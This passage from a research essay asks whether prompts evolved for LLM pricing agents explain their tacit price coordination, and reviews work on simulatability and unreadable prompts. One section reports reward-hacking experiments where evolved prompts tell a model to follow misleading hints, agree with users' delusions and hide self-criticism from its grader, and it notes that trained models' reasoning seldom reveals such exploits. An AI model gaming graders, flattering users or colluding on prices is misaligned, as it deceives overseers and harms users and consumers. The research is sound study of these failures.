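A single evolved prompt is too short for this method. It is more useful for comparing prompts from many separate searches, or for analyzing the notes that agents write while following a prompt. Tian's sellers produced 240 such notes per round in the training markets. Even then, the method is better at finding topics than rules. "Raise your price when your rival does" and "never raise your price when your rival does" are opposite rules, but they share so many words that they could easily end up in the same cluster. A four-word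 label also has little room for a condition such as "when your rival does."

### Turning the prose into a program

Rewriting the advice as if-then rules or computer code shows how much the prompt leaves unspecified. A program needs a number where the prompt has "a clear but not extreme discount". Anyone can then run the program thousands of times and compare its prices with those of the real agents. But the programmer has to fill the gaps, and the finished code does not show which parts the programmer added.

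Even a rule that looks complete can have large gaps. Robohub reports that 52 programmers automated the enforcement of speed limits in *Do Robots Dream of Electric Laws?*, a study by Lisa Shay, Woodrow Hartzog, John Nelson and Greg Conti. According to Practical Ethics, an Oxford University blog, some of the programs issued no tickets for a commute, while another issued one for every sensor reading above the limit.

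Language models can translate strategies into programs too. *Will Systems of LLM Agents Cooperate* used them to do this for a repeated prisoner's dilemma. The researchers fixed bugs in the programs by hand if the intention was clear, and otherwise discarded the strategy and generated a new one. They then checked the programs' behaviour, and on average it matched the strategies. GPT-4o's aggressive strategies cooperated in 26% of rounds against its cooperative ones, which cooperated with each other in practically every round. The researchers note, though, that an individual "aggressive" program might not be aggressive.

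The following example is an illustration and does not come from Tian's paper. It uses two pieces of advice from the pricing prompt, to be the cheaper "value" option and to "ratchet" upward with rivals. Two sellers both start at a price of 10 and see each other's price after every period. One programmer gives priority to being cheaper and chooses a discount of 5%:

*Program A: set your price 5% below your rival's last price.*

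Another gives priority to the ratchet:

*Program B: if your rival has just raised its price, raise yours by the same percentage. Otherwise, leave your price alone.*

The same prompt text is consistent with both a price war and a stable high price. If both sellers run program A, the price after t periods is 10 × 0.95ᵗ, so it falls to 9.50 after one period, 7.74 after five and about 5.99 after ten. If both run program B, the price stays at 10 because neither seller changes its price first.

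The size of the discount also matters. At 1%, program A would lower the price only to 9.04 after ten periods. The optimiser could not specify the size because Tian had banned specific numbers.

Program B is less stable than it looks. Suppose one seller tries a price of 11 in the first period and the other follows in the second. The first seller then sees a 10% increase and raises its price to 12.10, the other follows again, and by the tenth period both charge 16.11. If the programmer had interpreted the ratchet as restoring the original gap between the two prices, both sellers would have settled at 11. The prompt's advice to stop after a couple of weak results might halt the climb, but the programmer would have to decide when that advice overrides the ratchet.

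Inferring from the stable prices Tian reports that the sellers followed something like program B would be circular, because the rules were supposed to explain the stability. Many other programs would also keep prices stable, including one that ignores the rival and repeats its own last price.

Tian's prompt also defines its three positions by the competitors' median and highest prices. Here is what the definitions mean with three rivals and with one:

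| | Three rivals, at 8, 10 and 12 | One rival, at 10 |
|---|---|---|
| Lowest, median and highest price | 8, 10 and 12 | 10, 10 and 10 |
| VALUE (below the median) | Below 10 | Below 10 |
| IN-PACK (near the median) | Near 10 | Near 10 |
| PREMIUM (near or above the highest) | Near or above 12 | Near or above 10 |

With three rivals, a seller can take a middle position at 10 and stay well below the top price. With one rival, VALUE means charging less than the other seller, and a price of 10.05 is both IN-PACK and PREMIUM, although the prompt treats PREMIUM as a way to test the limits and not as a normal position. A programmer who copied the definitions exactly would still have to decide what a seller at 10.05 should do next.

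### Predicting an agent's next action

These methods can produce several lists of rules from one prompt, and choosing the one that reads best would be unwise. In *Evaluating Explainable AI* (2020), people rated one type of explanation among the best in quality, but it did not clearly help them predict what the model would do. A better test is simulatability, which that paper defines as a person's ability to predict a model's behaviour on new inputs. In forward simulation, the person predicts the output for a given input. In counterfactual simulation, the person sees one input and its output, then predicts what the model will do when the input changes.

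For a pricing prompt, the predictor would receive the extracted rules and a seller's history up to some period, and would predict the seller's next price. The history would come from a market that played no part in writing the prompt. Each prediction should start from the real history, because otherwise an early mistake would distort every later prediction. In the counterfactual version, the researcher changes one detail, such as replacing a rival's price increase with a cut, and runs the seller from that point to find the correct next price.

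The researcher can also change the prompt itself. In one of Karvonen and colleagues' cases, a model misstated the range of a function in 26 of 30 responses. When they renamed the function's parameters from "max" and "min" to "a" and "b", the error appeared in only 1 of 30. This drop would be expected if the parameter names caused the error, but not if weak arithmetic did.

High accuracy proves little by itself. When prices are stable, a predictor that just repeats the last price will do very well without any rules. The test therefore needs a baseline, a predictor that has the same history but has not seen the evolved prompt or the rules taken from it. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, measure the improvement over such a baseline with the normalized simulatability gain:

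NSG = (A_with − A_without) / (1 − A_without)

A_with and A_without are the predictor's accuracy with and without the explanation. A score of 1 means the explanation made every prediction correct, 0 means it did not help, and a negative score means it made the predictions less accurate. Suppose a predictor without the rules correctly predicts whether the price will rise, fall or stay the same 80% of the time, and the rules raise this to 85%. The score is 0.05/0.20 = 0.25, so the rules have removed a quarter of the errors.

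Mayne and colleagues applied the measure to 18 models' explanations of their own answers to yes-or-no questions, such as whether a patient had heart disease. The gain ranged from 11% to 37%, but between 5% and 15% of the explanations led all five predictors to the wrong answer. In one dilemma, GPT-5.2 chose to let a car drive on and kill four men rather than swerve and kill four women. It explained that it would not intervene when the numbers were equal, but it chose to swerve when the sexes were reversed.

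Sometimes a reader should make no prediction because the prompt gives too little information. *Do Models Explain Themselves?* (2023) lets people answer that they cannot infer what the model will do, and scores an explanation's precision separately from its generality. This approach suits the ratchet, which covers rising prices but has no clear instruction for falling ones. A reader might use it to predict every response to an increase correctly and still have no basis for predicting the response when a rival cuts its price.

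*Leakage-Adjusted Simulatability* (2020) excludes successful predictions when the input alone was enough to make them or the explanation gave the answer away. If the pricing prompt had included the line "charge 1.80", anyone could have predicted the price without learning how the sellers respond to each other, so Tian's ban is an advantage here.

Using language models to make predictions from rules is cheap, but the models may hardly use the rules. Poché, Jourdan and colleagues (2026), in *Limitations of Automated Simulatability*, asked models to predict the decisions of text classifiers, with and without explanations. The classifier had got half of the test cases wrong, so a predictor that always gave the correct category would score 0.5. The predictors scored above 0.7 on several datasets when they knew only the category names, and explanations added little. For a classifier that sorted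 biographies by profession, one explanation listed words about dentistry and teeth as signs of a dentist, and another listed words about scholarship and professors as signs that someone was not a dentist. The average score was 0.712 with either explanation.

When Poché and colleagues replaced the category names with labels such as "Class 1", the explanation that scored best only revealed the hidden names. They recommend using several predictors, testing more of the cases that the classifier gets wrong, and including an explanation that only reveals the names for comparison.

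A language model that predicts prices will also have learned plenty of standard pricing advice before it sees any extracted rules. A fair test would focus on periods when a seller did something that this advice would not suggest. It would also compare the extracted rules with a page of ordinary pricing tips and with the full evolved prompt, giving each to a separate predictor. If the tips worked as well as the rules, the rules would contain little specific to these sellers, and if the full prompt worked much better, the extraction would have lost something important. Tian's four test markets contain 240 pricing decisions on which to try this, but the paper reports no such test.

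### Rules without an order

Applied to the printed parts of Tian's prompt, these methods might produce a list like this:

| Condition | Action | Left open |
|---|---|---|
| Competitors' prices drift upward | Raise the price and keep the same relative gap | What to do when their prices fall |
| A couple of upward probes give weak results | Return to the best-confirmed prices and stay there | Whether this overrides the row above |
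| None (usual position) | Price clearly but not extremely below the competitors' median | The size of the discount, and what to do if the rival follows the same rule |
| The price would equal a competitor's | Avoid the tie | Whether to go up or down |

Each of these candidate rules gives a prediction that the sellers' records could contradict. The first implies that a seller will follow its rival's increases, and the second that it will soon abandon an increase of its own that does badly. Both conditions can hold at once, in which case the rules conflict. The printed passages do not rank them, so the model may follow one rule in one period and the other in the next.

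The grid-world constitution has numbered priorities, but they also leave some cases unresolved. Under its fourth rule, an agent heading for the same tile as a teammate picks a neighbouring tile instead. Since both agents follow this rule, both may turn away and leave the resource uncollected.

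## Do the agents understand the words as a human reader does?

The second premise is that agents understand the words of their prompts roughly as a human reader does. But since 2021, researchers have found many prompts that work well yet read like gibberish or like instructions for a different task. The best evidence for the premise comes from Fish and colleagues, who replaced pricing agents' written plans partway through a simulation and observed the effect on prices.

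### Prompts that work and read like nonsense

A language model converts each token of its input into a vector, a long list of numbers, and computes with the vectors. Around 2021, a popular way to adapt a model to a task was to learn the vectors directly instead of writing a prompt in words. The result, called a continuous prompt, has no text. To interpret one, researchers usually replaced each learned vector with the token whose vector was closest.

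Khashabi, Lyu and colleagues (2021), in *Prompt Waywardness*, found that this translation can come out as almost anything. They trained continuous prompts for five classification tasks with GPT-2, and minimised

task error + 0.01 × distance from a chosen text

so that the vectors would solve the task while staying close to the vectors of an unrelated sentence. The 62 chosen texts were instructions for other tasks and random sentences from a large corpus. On average, the translations matched about 94% of the chosen words, and accuracy fell by less than 2%. One prompt sorted news articles by topic with 89% accuracy, and its translation was an instruction to combine two facts and write down the conclusion. A prompt for rating film reviews translated into a line of computer code. In the paper's opening illustration, the translation even contradicts the task: the prompt classifies the sentiment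 of a review, but reads as a request to flip it. Vectors that translated into a correct description of the task did no better than those that translated into irrelevant text.

Infinitely many vectors lie closest to the same token, so translating a vector into its nearest token discards small differences that a deep network can turn into large differences in output. An evolved prompt doesn't have this problem, because the text itself is the input. Each token has one vector, so the reader and the model at least start from the same text.

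Ordinary tokens can also look like nonsense, however. Melamed, McCabe and colleagues (2023), in *Prompts have evil twins*, took a normal English prompt p*, collected 100 of a model's responses to it, and searched for another string p that made those responses as likely as possible. They measured the mismatch between the two prompts by the Kullback–Leibler divergence:

d(p*, p) = average of [log P(response | p*) − log P(response | p)]

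The average is over responses to p* and is zero when both prompts give every response the same probability. The search changed one token at a time. For comparison, GPT-4 read the same 100 responses and guessed the prompt.

One original prompt was "Name two ways to aerate soil." GPT-4 guessed "How can I aerate soil in my garden?", with a divergence of 19.4. The search found "Argaacter aerate soil kar két waysierno", with a divergence of 3.7. When the search started from GPT-4's guess, it found a closer match for about 92 of 100 prompts. Many of these "evil twins" also worked on models not used in the search. GPT-4, as judge, gave the top mark to 75 of 100 responses from Gemini Pro and 36 of 100 from Claude 3 Haiku. Penalizing unnatural text made the strings more readable but the match worse.

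The soil example is easier to explain than it looks, because the string contains "aerate soil" and "ways", and "két" is Hungarian for "two", a detail missing from GPT-4's fluent guess. Rakotonirina, Kervadec and colleagues (2024) argue in *Evil twins are not that evil* that much of the gibberish has a similar explanation. They generated ten-token strings that made Pythia 6.9B produce exactly the same continuation as a Wikipedia passage did, then deleted and replaced tokens to see which ones mattered.

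About a fifth of the tokens had no effect, probably because the search had to fill ten places. The last token was nearly always essential and usually led naturally into the continuation. Some of the others were fillers that many unrelated tokens could replace, and some were keywords that only related words could replace, such as "Iran" for "Tehran". Changing "Phoenix" to "Toronto" in one string changed the continuation from the largest city in Arizona to the largest city in Canada. The researchers could tell fairly well which tokens were important, though they had seen the continuation when they guessed.

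They then did the same to the original Wikipedia passages and found that, on average, they could remove 61% of the tokens without changing the continuation. This is a problem for close reading of prompts, because a reader gives some weight to every sentence, while the model's output may depend on only a few words. Still, continuing a passage for about eight tokens is very different from following a page of advice through 30 periods of trading, and most of the models in the study had not been trained to follow instructions.

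### Many prompts, one answer

In August 2026, Nando Tezoh, Umar and colleagues (2026) argued in *BAYESPROMPT* that the gibberish comes from the way researchers set up the search. Given an answer a, the usual method looks for the question q that maximises P(a | q), the probability of the answer given the question. This problem is ill-posed. Very different strings can do equally well, and nothing in the objective favours the ones a person might write. Bayes' rule adds the missing factor:

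P(q | a) ∝ P(a | q) × P(q)

Here P(q) is the probability of the question as a piece of text, which the language model can estimate. Suppose a garbled string produces the answer with probability 0.7 and a sensible question produces it with probability 0.6. The usual search picks the garbled string, but the Bayesian search picks the sensible question if it is a billion times more likely as text.

Nando Tezoh and colleagues start with a question that a reversed language model generates from the target answer. Their program then proposes small edits and uses the product above to accept or reject each one. On 371 question-and-answer pairs, with the small model Llama 3.2 1B, this method produced much more readable prompts than the older methods did, and the target answer was only slightly less likely after these prompts than after the original questions.

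An optimiser such as GPT-5.2 supplies P(q) without any special algorithm because it writes fluent text by default, so a search through its drafts hardly ever reaches strings like the soil example. Tian's restriction to plain letters, digits and punctuation removes some of the remaining possibilities. The existence of evil twins is therefore a weak argument against reading an evolved prompt.

A fluent prompt can still mislead its reader. In the BayesPrompt study, the search replaced a question about who had the most Wimbledon singles titles with one about an award for the world's best men's tennis player in 2018. The model answered "Roger Federer" to both, but anyone who saw only the replacement would be wrong about the original question. Similarly, several different pages of sensible pricing advice might produce the same steady prices, and the search would return whichever page the optimiser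 happened to write. Fluent text can also affect a model in ways that no reader would guess, as Agrawal and colleagues' prompt about honey did when it ruined a model's performance in mathematics.

We can test whether the agents understand a prompt as a human reader does by changing its meaning and seeing whether their behaviour changes as a reader would expect. This is a better test than the prompt's fluency, which doesn't settle the question.

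### Two openings and two price levels

Fish and colleagues first did this with the instructions at the top of their sellers' prompts. Their sellers were copies of GPT-4, in the version from June 2023, and each simulation lasted 300 periods. Every seller had the same top priority, to maximise the user's profit in the long run. Only the end of the opening paragraph varied:

- The *profit opening* asked the seller to explore many pricing strategies but not to "take actions which undermine profitability".
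- The *sales opening* also asked for exploration, "including possibly risky or aggressive options". It added that a price below the competitor's usually sells more, and that the seller should settle on a strategy only when confident that it was the most profitable.

Neither opening mentions collusion, retaliation or price wars, and few merchants would expect the choice between them to matter much. Fish and colleagues ran 21 simulations with each opening, always giving both sellers the same one. In the last 50 periods, prices were above the Nash level of 1.47 with both openings. They averaged 1.69 with the sales opening and were substantially higher with the profit opening, where they sometimes exceeded the joint monopoly price of 1.92 and total profit was close to the monopoly level. The price difference also appeared when demand varied at random.

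A human reader could have predicted the direction of the effect, since a reminder that low prices sell more should lead to lower prices. But the reminder gave the model no new information. When Fish and colleagues asked sellers with each opening whether undercutting a competitor usually increases sales, both groups answered "Yes" 20 times out of 20. The wording seems to have changed what the model gave weight to. An auction experiment had a similar result. Bidders earned 11.5% of the item's value on average when their instructions pointed out that lower bids mean lower payments, but only 0.6% when the instructions pointed out that higher bids win more often.

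Another change of wording did not work as an economist would expect. In theory, sellers who care less about the future should find it harder to keep prices high, because the quick gain from undercutting matters more to them than the losses that follow. Fish and colleagues rewrote the sales opening so that profit received sooner was "always preferred" to profit received later. The average price barely changed, from 1.689 to 1.685, but the sellers' notes became 1.8 times as likely to include concern about price wars. Fish and colleagues speculate that any mention of the future, even to play it down, led the model to give it more attention. A simpler explanation for the prices is that the instruction doesn't specify how strong the preference is, and a slight preference for early profit may not change anything. That explanation accounts less well for the extra concern about price wars, which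 a person reading the new instruction would not have predicted.

### Replacing an agent's plans

Each seller writes down plans, and also insights for the next period. The two openings led to different plans as well as different prices. Of the 88,419 sentences in the plans, 239 contain "price war" or "pricing war". Sellers with the profit opening wrote about 60% of those 239 sentences, although they wrote slightly less than half of all sentences.

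Such a sentence might be a plan to start a price war, so Fish and colleagues compared the embedding of each one with two reference points. One was the average embedding of four sentences about avoiding a price war, and the other was the average for four sentences about starting one. Of the 239 sentences, 221 were closer to the reference point for avoiding a price war. The method also sorted 14 test sentences correctly, but the test was easy because eight of them were the same sentences that defined the reference points.

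In the clusters described in the previous section, plans about undercutting the competitor were most over-represented under the sales opening, and plans about keeping the price within a profitable range were most over-represented under the profit opening. But another cluster was about reducing production costs, and one plan in it proposed coordinating with the production team. The simulation has no production team, and the cost is fixed. So some of what the sellers wrote sounds sensible but could not have guided their prices.

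A correlation between plans and prices doesn't show that the plans matter. The opening might affect both separately, with the plans as mere commentary. Nor is it enough to ask the model. When Fish and colleagues asked ChatGPT whether it would lead a merchant into collusion, it answered that it would not. They therefore developed a method they call implantation:

1. Choose sentences with a clear meaning from the sellers' own plans. The three about price wars included advice to "avoid drastic drops in our price to prevent a price war".
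2. Take a finished simulation and reset it to the moment before one seller sets its price in a given period.
3. Replace that seller's plans with one of the chosen sentences, and erase its insights in case they contradict it. Leave the opening, the costs and the price history as they were.
4. Run the model and record the new price.
5. Compare it with the price that the seller originally set in that period.

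They did this for all 42 simulations, both sellers and periods 2 to 13. With three sentences, that makes 3 × 42 × 2 × 12 = 3,024 new prices. They then repeated the procedure with four sentences about undercutting the competitor, for 4,032 more. The average changes in price were:

| Implanted sentence | Profit opening | Sales opening | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Avoid a price war | +0.020 | +0.058 | +0.039 |
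| Undercut the competitor | −0.050 | −0.025 | −0.038 |

The prices moved in the direction a person would expect from each sentence. Because everything else, including the rival's past behaviour, stayed the same, this is the strongest evidence so far that pricing agents act on roughly the plain meaning of written plans.

The effects are small. Fish and colleagues put each at about 5% of the monopoly markup (the monopoly price minus the cost), though their own prices give a figure nearer 4% (0.039/0.92). But this is the effect of a single sentence on the next price, and it could accumulate over many periods. The p-values for the combined effects are all below 0.0001, which is probably a little too low. Each original price serves as the comparison for several implants, and prices within one simulation are related, so the number of independent observations is far smaller than the total.

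Erasing the insights is a more serious complication, as Fish and colleagues acknowledge, because any change in price might come from the new sentence, the loss of the old plans or the loss of the insights. Comparing the two sets of implants largely resolves this problem. Both erased the same notes at the same points in the same simulations, yet one raised prices and the other lowered them, so the gap of 0.077 between the two effects must come from the sentences. The individual figures of +0.039 and −0.038 are less secure, because erasure could have shifted both of them up or down. In a separate experiment with a single seller, all 12 runs still reached the monopoly price when the insights were erased after every period. That is reassuring, but a seller with a competitor might react differently.

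### A disposition that the plans seldom state

Sellers with the profit opening charged higher prices than sellers with the sales opening, but the sentence about price wars raised their prices by only 0.020, compared with 0.058 for sellers with the sales opening. Fish and colleagues suggest that the profit opening had already given its sellers a "predisposition" to avoid price wars. If so, the sentence had less behavior left to change. The results for the undercutting sentences fit this explanation, because those sentences had more effect on the sellers that were less inclined to undercut.

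If so, the plans were a poor guide to the disposition. Even under the profit opening, only about one sentence in 300 contains "price war" or "pricing war". Someone reading the plans to learn why prices stayed high could easily have dismissed price wars as a minor concern.

The disposition might still have been in the notes, worded differently. A plan to keep the price within its profitable range has much the same effect as a plan to avoid a price war, without mentioning one. The table gives some support for this. The gap between the effects of the two kinds of sentence is 0.070 under the profit opening and 0.083 under the sales opening, so the implants moved both groups by similar amounts. The groups may have differed mainly in the notes that the implants replaced, with one set holding prices up and the other holding them down. Alternatively, the disposition may have come directly from the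 opening and the model's training, without being written in the notes. Implanting a neutral sentence, or the seller's own plans without the insights, would help distinguish these explanations.

A careful reader can find a disposition that an evolved prompt expresses in other words, but reading the prompt cannot reveal one that comes from training. In that case, the prompt could appear to do very little because the sellers already behave in the recommended way. Tian's sellers, whose prices were high from the start, probably had some such disposition.

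A further experiment by Fish and colleagues shows that the disposition doesn't depend on both sellers having the same opening. When one seller had the profit opening and the other had the sales opening, both still charged more than the Nash price. The first charged more than its rival and earned less, because the rival could undercut it. It charged less than it would have against another seller with the profit opening, which suggests that the sellers were responding to each other's prices.

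### How the sellers responded to each other

Fear of a price war makes sense if rivals really do answer price cuts with cuts of their own. To see whether they did, Fish and colleagues fitted a regression to the prices from period 101 onwards:

pᵢ(t) = a + γ pᵢ(t−1) + δ pⱼ(t−1) + error

Here pᵢ is the seller's own price and pⱼ is its rival's. The constant a varies across sellers and simulations, γ measures how strongly a seller sticks to its last price, and δ measures how strongly it follows its rival.

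| | Profit opening | Sales opening |
|---|---|---|
| Own last price (γ) | 0.484 | 0.280 |
| Rival's last price (δ) | 0.103 | 0.022 |

If a rival cuts its price from 1.92 to 1.66 for one period, a seller with the profit opening will on average charge 0.027 less in the next period (0.103 × 0.26) and 0.013 less in the one after, with the response continuing to fade. A seller with the sales opening will on average charge only 0.006 less in the next period, and the coefficient used to calculate that response is barely distinguishable from zero.

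Fish and colleagues describe this pattern as consistent with a scheme of rewards and punishments, in which sellers answer low prices with low prices and high prices with high ones. They also note that the sellers who wrote more about price wars responded more strongly. The link is suggestive, but ordinary competition would also produce a positive δ. In the example market, the most profitable reply to a rival at 1.47 is also 1.47, and the most profitable reply to a rival at 1.92 is 1.66. A seller that always chose the best reply to its rival's last price, without intending to punish, would lower its own price by about 0.42 for every 1 that the rival's price fell, which is four times the response measured under the profit opening.

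The measured response also looks too weak to deter price cuts. A seller that cut its price from 1.92 to 1.66 for one period, then went back, would gain about 7 in profit and then lose less than 3 in total from the rival's fading response. Responses to a large, sudden cut may be much stronger than this average, but testing this would require forcing one seller to cut its price in an experiment.

So the sellers may have been avoiding a price war that their rivals were never likely to start. The price war in their plans would then resemble the imaginary cliffs in Tian's prompt. Implanting a sentence about price wars changes the next price roughly as a reader would expect, but this cannot show that the sentence accurately describes the market or the rival.

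### From GPT-4's plans to an evolved prompt

The implantation experiment used a model from 2023, and Tian's sellers were copies of GPT-5.2. Fish and colleagues ran 21 new simulations with GPT-5.2 in February 2026, each lasting 300 periods. The average price was 1.79 and the average profit was 27.2, both between the Nash and monopoly levels. GPT-5.2 is much more capable than the 2023 model, but it still kept prices well above the competitive level without being told to.

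The GPT-5.2 simulations used only the profit opening, and the paper reports no analysis of GPT-5.2's plans, no implantation and no regression. So we don't know whether a few innocuous phrases still change GPT-5.2's prices, or whether a sentence in its plans does. Newer models generally follow instructions better, which might make the effect of a sentence larger. But GPT-5.2 also reasons at length before it answers, and may set aside a one-line plan that doesn't fit the sales figures.

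The implants were also very different from an evolved prompt. Each was a single sentence that GPT-4 had written as a plan for itself, and it replaced everything else in the seller's notes. In Tian's prompt, the other rules and the base prompt's call for wide exploration may outweigh any one sentence. The experiment also tested only whether prices went up or down, while a reader of Tian's prompt needs to know roughly how large a discount the model will choose as well.

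The method would be easy to apply to Tian's markets. A researcher could reset one to the middle of a run and replace the advice to follow rivals' prices upward with advice, similar in length and style, to hold the price when rivals raise theirs. The sellers would keep their own notes, which would avoid the problem with erasure. Deleting the rule would show whether the seller needs it, but not how the model interprets it. If the seller followed its rival upward under the original wording and held its price under the new one, the model would be interpreting that rule much as a person does.

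## Do the written rules account for what the agents do?

The third premise, that agents act on the written rules and on little else, claims both that each written rule has an effect and that nothing important is left out of the prompt. Either claim can be false while the other is true. A seller might understand all eleven rules in its prompt but ignore ten of them, with the remaining rule explaining everything it does. Or every rule might affect what the seller does, but the prompt might not mention the habit that keeps prices high.

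To test these claims, a researcher has to change the text and see what happens. Fish and colleagues did this with individual sentences in sellers' plans. The best evidence about whole evolved prompts comes from research on single agents.

### Prompts that state an exploit

Biddulph and Carroll investigated whether an evolved prompt reveals how a model games its score. They ran GEPA in three environments whose scoring rules had a deliberate flaw:

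- *Hinted questions.* The model answers multiple-choice questions. Half of them include a hint that points to a wrong answer, such as a black square next to one option or a fake piece of grading code. On those questions, only the hinted answer earns the reward.
- *Trusting users.* A user asks about a delusional idea, for example that the new streetlights are there to watch them. Notes on earlier conversations show whether the user trusts AI blindly or checks its advice. With trusting users, the model earns the reward by agreeing.
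- *Word chains.* The model links two words through common phrases and then has to list reasons why each link might be invalid. The model that grades the links also reads this criticism, so an honest answer tends to score worse.

The acting agent was Qwen3-30B-A3B. GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude 4.5 Opus were the optimisers in separate runs. For comparison, Biddulph and Carroll trained the same model on the same flawed scores by reinforcement learning. The trained model writes out its reasoning before it answers, and reading that reasoning is a common way to catch misbehaviour.

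For each response that used the exploit, GPT-5 judged whether the evolved prompt or, for the trained model, the reasoning stated it. Among systems that used the exploit often, the prompts stated it more consistently than the trained model's reasoning in all three environments. The gap was widest for word chains. Where the model used the exploit more than 60% of the time, prompts from most versions of GEPA stated it in 93% of cases, and the trained model's reasoning in 1%. The best word-chain prompt instructed the model to call every link valid and never express doubt. The trained model had also stopped criticising its answers, but its reasoning hardly ever mentioned this.

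The judge was fairly reliable, matching two people's labels in 88% of comparisons, while the two people agreed with each other on 93%. The prompts were easier to judge than the reasoning. When Claude Opus 5 rejudged 500 prompts and 500 samples of reasoning, it disagreed with GPT-5 on 4% of the prompts and 18% of the reasoning. An evolved prompt usually states the exploit as an instruction, but the reasoning often describes something similar without giving a motive, so a reader has to guess the motive. The choice of judge does affect the comparison for trusting users. With Claude Opus 5 as the judge, the reasoning's figure for the models that used the exploit most would have been about 75% instead of 45%.

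The 93% comes from searches in which the optimiser's instructions included a request for exploits. Three of the four versions of GEPA in the study had this request. With ordinary GEPA, the word-chain figure was only 32%, and it comes from a single run, the only ordinary one that used the exploit more than 60% of the time. The request made almost no difference to the figure for hinted questions, where the exploit is easy to find.

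Biddulph and Carroll added the request because their optimisers seemed reluctant to suggest exploits, probably due to safety training. Tian's optimiser was also GPT-5.2, and a safety-trained model may also avoid openly recommending collusion between sellers. It might then write advice that has the effect of collusion without describing it.

### Instructions that had little effect

A prompt can also state an exploit that the model doesn't use. Biddulph and Carroll counted how often the judge's reading of a prompt matched the model's behaviour:

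| | Prompts that state the exploit | Of these, prompts that produced it at least 40% of the time | Among prompts that produced it at most 20% of the time, those that state it anyway |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hinted questions | 603 of 632 | 85% | 30 of 56 |
| Trusting users | 36 of 86 | 78% | 2 of 47 |
| Word chains | 31 of 99 | 87% | 2 of 39 |

The middle column suggests that reading the prompts can help predict behaviour, although 40% is a low threshold for saying that a model follows an instruction. Most of the 30 cases in the last column, which are more troubling, involve one kind of hint, in which the user's message includes an earlier answer from the assistant and only repeating that answer earns the reward. The evolved prompts instructed the model to repeat it, but the user also asked the model not to anchor on its previous response, and Qwen often obeyed the user.

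To check this explanation, Biddulph and Carroll deleted the user's request and left the evolved prompt unchanged. The average reward rose from 0.69 to 0.87, and on the hinted questions it reached 0.98. So the model understood the instruction, but how much the instruction affected its behavior depended on the user's request, a single sentence elsewhere in the input.

Tian's sellers receive similarly conflicting instructions, to explore widely in the base prompt and to stay with what works in the evolved prompt. A reader who sees only the evolved prompt cannot tell which instruction the sellers follow.

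### What happens when the text is gone

If a written rule causes a behaviour, deleting the rule should reduce that behaviour. Biddulph and Carroll had Gemini 3 Pro remove every passage that might induce the exploit and keep the rest. One prompt for hinted questions shrank to a single line about answer format. A prompt for trusting users lost its instructions for telling users apart, leaving only advice to correct everyone gently. The edits reduced the exploit in all three environments and raised the score on the behaviour the researchers wanted.

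For word chains, the share of answers without honest self-criticism fell from 47% to 25%, so the text accounted for roughly half of the behaviour. The rest may have come from traces of the exploit in the remaining text, or from the model itself, since Qwen tended to be overconfident about its chains before any optimisation.

Biddulph and Carroll did find such traces. One edited prompt still described the model as "a logic engine designed to interact with a grading script", and the model copied the answer from the fake grading code more often. Another recommended jargon such as "Quantum" and "Surveillance", which led the model to support users' delusions with pseudoscience. Neither prompt instructed the model to use the exploit.

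In an earlier version of the word-chain task, two rules together led the model to conceal weak links. Some prompts prohibited weak links and required every chain to have exactly three words. When the model could not satisfy both rules, it usually wrote a three-word chain with a weak link and did not mention the weakness. A list of rules extracted from these prompts would include both requirements but not the concealment. Biddulph and Carroll think a careful reader would notice something odd about such prompts, which is plausible when the reader already knows the exploit.

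That knowledge made a large difference to the editing in one environment. When Gemini received only a general definition of cheating, the word-chain figure fell only from 47% to 43%, because Gemini did not treat lines such as "Do NOT include critique" as cheating. It did not have the users' messages, all of which asked for criticism. In the other two environments, the general definition worked about as well as the specific one. Someone who reads a pricing prompt to learn how sellers coordinate has a harder task, because they have no definition of the mechanism to search for.

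### Shorter prompts that work as well

Many lines in the evolved prompts had little or no measurable effect on the reward. Biddulph and Carroll had Gemini divide each prompt into small segments and propose five combinations to remove in each of 20 rounds. The program scored every shortened prompt, and Gemini saw the results before the next round. In every environment, Biddulph and Carroll could cut prompts to less than half their length and keep at least 95% of the reward. The exploit was stated as often in the shortened prompts as in the originals.

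The best word-chain prompt shrank from 1,787 characters to 663, and its reward rose slightly, from 0.63 to 0.65. It lost its explanation of the scoring and most of its advice on finding links, but kept the instruction to express no doubt. Removing more than half of a prompt can therefore leave the behaviour intact if the exploit stays. This supports the deletion results, because it means the drop after removing the exploit was not just the effect of a shorter prompt.

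Shortening a prompt also shows what the model does without instructions. The full prompt for the black-square task had two parts: choose the marked option if there is one, and otherwise answer from knowledge. The shortened version kept only the first part but still earned 0.82, compared with 0.89 for the full prompt. Since half of the questions have no square, the model must have answered at least 64% of those correctly, even if it chose the marked option whenever there was one. It needed no rule for this because its training had already taught it to answer questions correctly.

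The missing rule is easy to guess in that case, but not always. When Biddulph and Carroll first tried the word-chain task, they asked for self-criticism less forcefully. The model rarely criticised itself under any prompt, so the evolved prompts did not need to mention the exploit. Biddulph and Carroll expect a prompt to mention a useful behaviour only if the model would otherwise do too little of it. By that logic, Tian's optimiser would not need to write down whatever had kept prices high from the start.

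### How far the evidence reaches

These experiments make a strong case that evolved prompts often state what a model has been rewarded for doing, but their conditions were close to ideal for finding this. Biddulph and Carroll deliberately chose exploits that a model can carry out without reasoning, because they expected prompts to be more informative than written reasoning in those cases. For more complicated exploits, they expect the two to be about equally informative. "Choose the option with the black square" completely describes what the model does, whereas keeping prices high against a rival takes a series of decisions, each depending on the last.

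The experiments also had only one acting model, and each instance worked alone, so a prompt that described the exploit described the whole mechanism. The judge checked only whether a prompt mentioned the exploit. That is enough to detect cheating, but to explain coordination, we would also need to know how much of the agents' behaviour the prompt's wording explains.

### The grid-world constitution, rule by rule

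The evolved constitution in *Evolving Interpretable Constitutions for Multi-Agent Coordination* is a better test of the premise in one respect, because several agents share it and its rules come already separated. The researchers scored only whole constitutions. Their one ablation varied the number of populations in the search and left the rules alone. The published figures still allow a rough check of each rule, with the HHH constitution (helpful, harmless, honest) for comparison:

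| Rule | Evidence of an effect |
|---|---|
| 1. Deposit First | Agents deposited resources about 1.1 turns after gathering them, compared with 3.2 under HHH |
| 2. Survival Focus | None, since two agents also survived under HHH |
| 3. Gather & Deposit | Agents gathered 15.3 times each, compared with 8.5 under HHH, but they also had more turns free |
| 4. Dynamic Targeting | No figures on where the agents moved |
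| 5. Share Resources | Gifts and messages together made up 0.9% of actions |
| 6. Report Rich Cluster | Three broadcasts in the one run whose messages appear in full |
| 7. Conflict Avoidance | No attacks or thefts, but none under HHH either |

The "Deposit First" rule has the best evidence, because the agents' behaviour changed in the specific way the rule describes. The agents hardly used the sharing rule. 0.9% of the roughly 180 turns in a run is only one or two actions, and some of those were broadcasts.

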